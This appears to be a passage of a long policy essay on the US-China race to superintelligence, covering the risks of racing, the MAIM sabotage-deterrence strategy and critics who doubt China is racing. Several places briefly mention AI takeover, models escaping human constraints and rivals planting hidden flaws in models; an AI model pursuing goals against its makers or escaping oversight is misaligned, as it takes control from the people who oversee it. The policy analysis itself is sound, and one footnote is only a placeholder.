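Anthropic's fear that AI could replace the human enforcers of authoritarian rule applies to the United States as well as to China. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated armed forces could make coups more likely, whether by foreign hackers, people at the companies that build the systems or leaders already in office. Ordinary politics might not correct the problem. Voters restrain a government by threatening to remove it, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that those in power can also restrict voters, such as by limiting free speech, and that AI may help those in power more than it helps the public.

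One safeguard would be to build an ASI that refuses unlawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to. Someone would then have to decide which principles override its operators' instructions. Katzke and Futerman think this requires work in political philosophy and institutional design as well as computer science, and a hurried, secret project would, in their view, leave little room for it.

This is probably the least certain of the three barriers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment would follow, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain why the means of correcting abuses would fail. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and its democracy survived. But ASI might be able to run ministries and police cities, which atomic bombs cannot do. Much would depend on how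 many separate institutions had to agree before anyone could use it.

The danger at home may also do little to deter the leaders who decide whether to race. A president or party leader who expected to control ASI might not see the extra power as a drawback. Citizens have more reason to worry about it, so the danger is a stronger argument for the public to oppose a race than it is grounds for predicting that governments will avoid one.

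### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but they do not assume that the racing state wins. They describe three risks for a state that races: being overtaken, ending up in a war and losing control of what it builds. At most one state can come first, and it may not be the one most eager to compete. A government that pushed a hesitant rival into racing could lose to that rival.

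They worry that war could start by accident as well as by deliberate attack. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear state that was losing ground might hand launch decisions to AI, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them. Such an AI could overlook things that people grasp intuitively, or an adversary could manipulate it. These dangers could arise long before anyone had ASI, even if ASI would not give its owner a decisive advantage.

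Rendall and colleagues also question what Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" was supposed to achieve. As they read him, the United States would reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack. It would then either intimidate Beijing into accepting an American safety regime or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. The plan also requires a US government that wants a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

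### If ASI arrives gradually

Much of Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on a sudden leap in capability. Gradual progress would give researchers more time to work on control, and if rivals kept rough parity, there would be no decisive advantage to race for. The arguments for and against racing would then both be weaker.

In a harder, intermediate case, progress keeps accelerating without sudden jumps. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a small economic lead can then grow even if everyone follows the same path. In a made-up example, a rival is always one year behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader stays twice as capable as the rival. But if the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, then three, then one and a half, the leader is twice as capable after a year and nearly nine times as capable ten and a half months later.

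Katzke and Futerman consider this route to dominance less likely, because the losing states would see the result coming and could intervene early, and because the benefits of gradual progress tend to spread across borders. If they are right about early intervention, a slower advance would reduce the danger of losing control but give rivals longer to consider an attack. Two contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about which effect matters more. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far others have got, so a faster race could be more stable if it were also more transparent. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. The transparency Kreps hopes for seems unlikely in a race for a decisive weapon, because each side would have strong reasons to hide its progress.

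### If losing control is unlikely

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would knowingly risk losing control of ASI. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A Chinese ASI would lead to either Chinese dominance or loss of control. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. A smaller chance of losing control would make building even more attractive.

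But control is only one of the three barriers. If, again using made-up numbers, building also carries a 10% chance of provoking a war and a 5% chance of tyranny at home, the chance of at least one of the three disasters is about 23%, and building becomes the worse bet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point without numbers. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of disruptions ending in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines through competition. Making AI do what its makers intend would by itself remove only the first.

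A government may not see losing control of a superintelligence and Chinese dominance as equally bad. If it thinks losing control is ten times worse, a 2% chance of losing control matters as much as a 20% chance of Chinese dominance. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a game in which two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Whether pausing is the better choice depends on how bad each state thinks the catastrophe would be compared with the advantage of winning. The 15% is their own reading of surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. If the risk were smaller, the catastrophe would have to be worse for a pause to make sense.

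### If the rival builds regardless

The argument is weakest when a rival is certain to build superintelligence. In Katzke and Futerman's example, there is a 20% chance that China builds it. If that chance were 100%, the dangers of racing would no longer outweigh the danger of China building it, assuming all the bad outcomes counted equally.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that a greater danger would not stop a race that had already begun. In simplified form, suppose ASI is equally likely to cause a global catastrophe whoever builds it. If the system works, the state that comes first wins the prize and the other gets nothing. If it does not, both suffer the same catastrophe. Because the risk is the same either way, only the prize affects whether a state prefers to come first. Each state would then deploy even when it expected to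 lose by doing so. Tan expects that even a serious accident would not change this, because the winner would still take everything.

The catastrophe cancels out of the comparison only if joining the race does not make it more likely. Suppose the risk is 10% if one state builds alone and 15% if a second joins and wins. The second state should then hold back only if the gap between defeat and catastrophe is more than 17 times as large as the gap between victory and defeat.[^1] Someone thinking of human extinction might easily accept that ratio, but a government that sees defeat as the end of its country might not. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that if the catastrophe is bad enough, a state should pause even against a rival that keeps racing.

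Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the premise that a rival is certain to race whatever happens, and they take no position on what a state should do in that case. They argue that no government is guaranteed to race and that a state that does so may bring about the threat it feared. They think a state can influence its rival better by threatening to disrupt the rival's project and by offering an agreement that both sides can check.

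[^1]: placeholder

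## The case for deterring a bid for dominance

A state that fears a rival's ASI project could threaten to sabotage it instead of trying to outrun it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If each great power could sabotage the others' most advanced AI projects, and all of them knew that a bid for dominance would bring sabotage, none would have much reason to make such a bid.

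The idea of limiting AI by force is a little older than MAIM. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recalls in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2023 proposed an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. MAIM relies on the spies, hackers and armed forces that states already have, so it can begin without a treaty.

### How the threat would work

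Like the case for racing, MAIM starts from the assumption that ASI could let one state dominate the rest. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, reverses the usual American viewpoint by asking how the United States would respond if Beijing were about to achieve such dominance. It argues that any state facing such a rival would have a national security emergency and might threaten sabotage rather than give up its power. Rivals would also have reason to act if they expected the project to lose control of its ASI, because that would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that even the racing state's allies would have reason to be alarmed.

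Each state would begin by watching its rivals' leading projects, at first through ordinary espionage. It would then tell them what it would treat as a bid for dominance. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. If a rival started one anyway, the state would climb an "escalation ladder" that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down. Meanwhile, both sides would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that sabotage became impossible, and inspections would gradually replace spying. Hendrycks and Khoja want this arrangement to last for some years, until states can replace it with one they can verify.

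*Superintelligence Strategy* forecasts that states will behave in roughly this way and recommends that they make the resulting standoff as stable as they can. The recommendation could be bad even if the forecast is right, for instance if states did resort to sabotage and it led to a war.

In 2025, RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that threatening a rival's AI project is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercive act is the attempt to dominate everyone, and that sabotage would be self-defence. But the state building ASI may also sincerely believe it is defending itself. MAIM therefore gives frightened states an alternative to racing, but does not remove the security dilemma.

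### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and find that MAIM lacks most of them or has them only doubtfully. The main differences are these:

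| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress towards dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the danger arrives |
| How easily others can see the trigger | Usually easily | With difficulty, since progress is gradual and partly hidden |
| How likely the response is to succeed | Very likely | Unknown |
| What the response destroys | Much of the attacker's country | Ideally, only the AI project |

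Some of the seven matter less than they first appear to. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might not know who had attacked it, or might be unable to hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state sabotages a project because it sees the project as a threat, and the prospect of sabotage can deter a rival even if nobody could later prove who did it.

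This reply works for the threat as a whole but not for the escalation ladder, which is meant to send the developer a message. If a training run fails and the developer can't tell whether China, Russia or a bug caused the failure, it doesn't learn which activity to stop. An attacker that wants to be understood has to give up some deniability, and so accept more risk of reprisal.

MAIM works only if rivals see the danger in time, their attack succeeds, their threat is believable, and the target's response stays limited.

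### Seeing the danger in time

An intelligence recursion is a late place to draw a line. The MIRI essay warns that the step from acceptable automation to a decisive weapon could be very short, so a rival would have to watch closely and respond almost at once. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack, a tactic analysts call salami slicing. This is easy to imagine because AI is already helping to build its successors, as Amodei described in September 2026, and nobody can say exactly when assistance becomes automation.

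Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make a recursion possible, has other problems. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and further training or better tools can make a finished model much more capable. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all of this from a distance. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold points out that a state could miss a real advance until a rival was already dominant, or mistake normal work for a threat and attack for no reason.

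Better access would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, predicts that states will use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs good information about a particular project before it can credibly threaten it, and the threat is supposed to be how it gets that information. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else that the rival values, but states tend to resist that kind of blackmail.

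Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce ASI, which would leave time to disrupt it. Delaney largely agrees in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate. If progress were too fast, China might notice too late, and if it were too slow, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. At speeds between these, China would probably have time to react.

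Defenders also argue that a red line can be vague. Hendrycks and Khoja note that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. In Delaney's example, Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but the threat still makes it more careful. These cases show that vague threats can work, but in both, little is lost by staying well away from the line. Staying well away from a vague line around automated research would mean giving up profits, because companies make money by building AI that can do more of a researcher's job.

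### Whether sabotage would stop a project

The largest AI projects are currently vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja describe data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take years and slow developers down.

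An attack might delay a project without stopping it. Abecassis writes that developers monitor training closely and could go back to a version saved before the damage. The Stuxnet computer worm, which physically wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware spread across several sites and operators might be even harder to hit all at once, and staff could cut the power when they noticed something wrong. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both continued to develop AI, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is small.

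The threat of delay may not deter a state that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a government values dominance at 100, would lose 10 if sabotage ended its project, and would neither gain nor lose by holding back. It should still race unless sabotage has a better than 91% chance of working. If the rival also threatened punishment that raised the loss to 100, anything above 50% would be enough. Abecassis fears that MAIM would push states toward such threats. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the other side regret it. Denial is usually less likely to escalate a conflict. If sabotage can't reliably deny a rival ASI, the threatening state will be tempted to target the rival's cities, economy or army.

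Rehman and his colleagues also argue that a state giving in to the threat would lose its AI programme, about what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack never comes. This argument is most convincing if the rival demands an end to all advanced AI. But Hendrycks and Khoja want threats tied to especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, so a state that complied could keep the rest of its AI industry.

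They also think MAIM would be useful against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it fortified its projects while refusing to talk, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. Delaney suggests that if China inserted hidden flaws into American models, or merely claimed that it had, American commanders might not trust those models with anything important. Such sabotage would also be bad for safety, though, because it could produce a system that does something its makers did not intend.

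### A believable threat and a limited reply

Deterrence works only if a state believes that its rival would attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments now regard training an AI model as legitimate business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. China would risk a war only if it were very confident that an American project was about to end its independence, and it might not be. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes, and they remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that spying on foreign AI projects and preparing cyberattacks against them is already part of the work of intelligence agencies and cyber commands.

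China would also have to worry about retaliation. In 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney cite this as a reason for China to hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same policy as their example of a vague threat that works. If the threat does deter attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on data centres, which would count against MAIM.

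The state with the project can deliberately make this problem worse. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: protecting it, threatening to retaliate, and giving rivals reasons not to attack, such as openness or a share of the technology. The first two would undermine MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney sketch an American strategy that combines the two, with hardened facilities, secrecy about progress and an advance promise of massive retaliation. They call it risky, but they do not think it obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm understandings about red lines and escalation.

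The conditions also conflict. A covert cyberattack is a credible threat and unlikely to start a war, but it may not accomplish much. A missile strike could do far more damage, but for that reason a rival might doubt that anyone would order one. The escalation ladder is meant to solve this by letting a state prove its resolve gradually. It requires both governments to roughly agree on how serious each rung is, and Delaney warns that an attack on AI infrastructure could look more aggressive than the attacker intended, because that infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power.

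Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American ASI to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it will then act, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the standoff delays AI by at least six months. The figures are one analyst's guesses, and the steps are less independent than the multiplication assumes. Delaney notes, for example, that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. He also counts the second step as true only if attacks cause the delay, so a threat that worked without being carried out does not fit well into the estimate.

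### When states attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND research by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that push a state towards a preventive war over AGI and puts the overall probability of one low. Much depends on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI sums up whether the race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It describes a dilemma, because telling policymakers how much AI could change may raise the danger, but keeping them uninformed seems crazy.

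MAIM cannot avoid this trap, because it depends on the same belief. Leaders will not threaten anyone over AI if they see it as an ordinary industry, but if they think a foreign laboratory is about to end their country's independence, they may not stop at the less severe measures. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. An understanding between Washington and Beijing would not remove that risk.

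The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's. These attacks have had mixed results, and an attacker may have to strike repeatedly. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never replaced it. But after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret effort to enrich uranium, and outsiders discovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost to Stuxnet. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment sites, and three months later Hendrycks and Khoja still described American preemption there as "ongoing".

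None of those countries had nuclear weapons or could match its attacker's strength. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. The United States and China can now destroy each other's cities, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless, unless an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. AI is also harder to destroy than a reactor, because a developer can keep copies of a model elsewhere and run them on whatever chips survive.

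An attack might be more likely as part of another war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race could help turn a crisis there into fighting. Delaney observes that strikes on AI facilities would seem much less outlandish if the United States and China were already at war over Taiwan.

### Slower projects or hidden ones

If MAIM worked as intended, it would slow the most dangerous kinds of AI research and leave more time to work on the control problem. But the threat of sabotage could also have the opposite effect. A government that expected sabotage would have good reason to disperse its computers, put some underground and tell outsiders as little as possible. It might also hurry through the dangerous stage, since its project would be most at risk of sabotage just before it succeeded. Secrecy would make it harder for rivals to judge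 when to act and would keep out independent researchers who might notice that a system was unsafe.

Even a successful delay does not necessarily create time for safety work. A laboratory set back three months by sabotage will probably spend that time on repairs and security, and may then feel that it has to catch up.

The recommendation also conflicts with what most advocates of an American lead want. Delaney lists policies for those who prefer MAIM to an American race, and one is to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see into American projects and disrupt them without missiles. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, by contrast, want to stop theft. One defender of MAIM, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that stealing a model is a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft may calm a frightened government, but it also gives a dangerous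 system to another state that could lose control of it.

Which effect would be stronger probably depends on timing. Advanced AI now needs large, visible data centres, so a state that made threats soon could easily reach its rivals' projects. The longer it waits, the more those rivals can harden and scatter their facilities. But few governments will threaten anyone before they think the danger is close. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to inspections before concealment gets far, since a state can only reasonably accept limits if it can detect cheating and stop it.

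Some of the critics have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare for adversaries armed with advanced AI, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. This reduces what a country could lose by coming second, which Jervis thought mattered most in a security dilemma. The strategy would help little against an ASI that could overpower every defence, or one that nobody controlled.

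Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals can see factories and large buildings far more easily than they can judge what a model can do, and attacks on these sites would be more likely to work. He acknowledges that this earlier red line would postpone some of AI's benefits. MAIM would also lose much of its appeal to governments, which is that they could keep developing advanced AI as long as nobody made a bid for dominance.

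## The case that the race rests on a mistaken picture of the rival

A fourth group of writers thinks that China was not racing to ASI when Americans began to say it was, and that an American policy based on that belief is the most likely thing to make it start. They reject an assumption shared by advocates of racing and advocates of deterrence, that Beijing wants ASI or soon will. If the fourth group is right, the case for building ASI first loses its third premise, that the rival will keep building whatever anyone else does.

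### A race with one runner

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, makes this argument in "The most dangerous fiction", a 2026 book chapter. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a China determined to reach superintelligence first and turn it into lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The supposed fiction is that China is racing for a decisive strategic advantage. Chinese companies do compete with American ones to build and sell good models. A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the existing AGI race is mostly among American companies.

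In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo traces the American belief partly to people worried about AI safety, who had proposed restricting computing hardware as a way to govern AI in general. Around 2021 and 2022, their concern about misuse by anyone narrowed to concern about China, just as officials were looking for "choke points" in Chinese technology. In October 2022, the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chip exports. Triolo points out that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but now wants the United States to win one.

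Triolo also writes that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian, with little or no connection to the military. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI and Anthropic are civilian too, and Amodei worries about what a government could do with a powerful system once a company had built it.

### Who benefits from talk of a race

"When the chips are down", an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. One of the four drew on it for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which collects cases in which companies invoked competition with China to get something they wanted. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public funding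 to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

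Some of those who warned about China also won large contracts. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to 10 billion dollars, and Scale won one worth 249 million. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than 1.5 billion dollars.

Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. But a company can profit from a true warning, and Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. Companies' interests also differ. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. The lobbying helps explain why Washington believes there is a race, but it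 isn't evidence of whether China is racing.

### What Beijing and Chinese companies appear to want

American alarm began in 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and that China had to master advanced chips and basic software. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that he also warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges".

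None of this amounts to a plan for ASI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, is about spreading AI through the economy, and Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The government also has not moved to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state-led AGI project would need. Chinese developers have much less funding too. Zhipu, one of the leading ones, has raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", including making models cheaper to run and putting them into robots.

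More recent evidence supports this case less well. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 encourages researchers to explore paths to AGI. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and in 2017 it could safely be read that way. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that this reading no longer works, because the new plan lists general-purpose models separately. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it matters most. The plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Many Chinese scientists also expect AGI to require robots that learn from the physical world, which would take much longer than an intelligence explosion in software.

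Chinese companies have been bolder than their government. At Alibaba's annual conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu said that AGI now looked certain and that AI would advance beyond it to a superintelligence able to improve itself. ChinaTalk (2025) described this as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted ASI. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so like American companies it has a commercial reason to talk this way. In *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considered self-improving AI "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but mostly not yet in ASI.

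Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is therefore stronger for the Chinese state than for Chinese companies, and for 2025 than for late 2026. But the American government is not clearly racing to ASI either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. In both countries, the companies have been more explicit than the governments about what they want to build.

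### What Chinese writers fear

On 16 November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning about superintelligence that didn't use the term. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

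The article does not call for a slowdown. Its final part, as summarised on the journal's website in 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a fair and reasonable global AI governance system together"), says governments should keep AI under human control while leaving industry room to experiment. Two months earlier, China's minister of state security had listed six main risks from AI, including one to the political regime itself. Rao (2026) reported both the list and Beijing's refusal to slow down in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. A party that worries about losing control has a reason not to rush, but it might still decide to build ASI if it thought the Americans were about to.

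Chinese writers who discuss American intentions mostly think the United States wants to contain China. Qing Yuan accuses "certain countries" of treating too much of AI as a security matter, imposing repeated export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan argues that these actions make the great powers trust each other less and prevent them from cooperating on military AI. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the state-run *Global Times* that Washington fears China will catch up if America slows down, so containing China is pushing safety aside. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, also quotes his warning that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in an existing lead. Amodei's critics in Beijing believe he wants to use it that way.

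Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), writes that the United States regards AI as a tool of national security and is trying to consolidate its advantage. He mentions discussions about placing roughly 5% of leading AI companies' shares in a vehicle the government would choose, and the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project. Stargate is a private venture of OpenAI and its partners, although President Trump announced it at the White House. Zhou treats it as part of a government strategy, much as Americans often treat the plans of Chinese companies.

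These sources are biased, since Chinese state media want China to look peaceful and America aggressive. But Beijing's officials read them, and the same complaint turns up in private. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after Washington released its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

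### The bomb that Germany was not building

Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project" took its name from a programme that began with a similar fear. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium atoms could split. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that the discovery might make a new kind of bomb possible. It added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Many of the scientists who later built the American bomb had fled Hitler and knew how good their former colleagues were.

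The fear was reasonable, since Germany had a uranium project and had started it early. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the work. German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Also in 1942, the US Army took charge of the American effort and turned it into the Manhattan Project, which cost about 2 billion dollars and employed some 125,000 people at its peak.

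In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German physicist, which indicated that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the project around the end of that year because its original purpose was gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test followed on 16 July, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

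By then the project had other purposes. The war with Japan was still going on, and officials would have found it hard to explain spending 2 billion dollars on a weapon they never used. Rotblat later recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

Moscow noticed the American bomb project early, partly because of the efforts to hide it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Spies later supplied far better information. Even so, the Soviet programme stayed small until the war ended. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made it a top priority, and the first Soviet bomb exploded four years later. The Soviet Union would probably have built one eventually anyway. But the American project, begun as a race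 against Germany, which soon dropped out, gave the Soviet Union an urgent reason to race.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials had little idea how many missiles the Soviets were building. An intelligence estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviets could have 100 of them in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, tended to give higher estimates than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

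American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and historians now usually put the number at about four. The United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles at that point, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

The build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev had tried to station shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. When that failed, the Soviet Union built long-range missiles in large numbers. By 1972 it had about 1,500 to America's 1,054, the gap Kennedy had warned about more than a decade earlier.

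Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, acknowledged much of this in a speech in September 1967. He said that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. The Soviets would have wanted a substantial missile force even if the Americans had judged their plans correctly, and Khrushchev had helped to provoke the American build-up.

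### How a false belief comes true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. States in a trust dilemma can likewise bring about what they fear.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of two governments values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between them at 2, and holding back alone at 0. Both prefer mutual restraint, but if one thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is racing, it should race too. At exactly one in three, holding back is worth two-thirds of 4, or about 2.7, and racing is worth the same. If an exaggerated report raises Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing is racing from 20% to 40%, Washington races.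 Beijing sees this and races as well, and the Chinese programme then seems to prove the report right.

Triolo thinks something like this is already happening. American controls gave Huawei and other Chinese companies a reason to rebuild the chip supply chain at home, and China retaliated with restrictions on rare earths and other minerals. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this a "snowball effect", in which a cornered China looks for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. This could become dangerous even if Beijing does not want ASI. Triolo suggests that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, they might move against the island when they otherwise would not.

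But this self-fulfilling prophecy has been slow to come true. American officials have talked about a race for years, and four years after the first big export controls Beijing has not begun anything like Stalin's crash programme. In 1945 Stalin was responding to a weapon that had just destroyed two cities, whereas nobody has yet shown Chinese leaders what ASI could do. A visible intelligence explosion in an American laboratory would be a much closer parallel to Hiroshima than any speech or export rule. Chinese companies' growing interest in self-improving AI may also have more to do with the success of coding agents than with anything Washington has said.

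### Why a rival's intentions may not settle the matter

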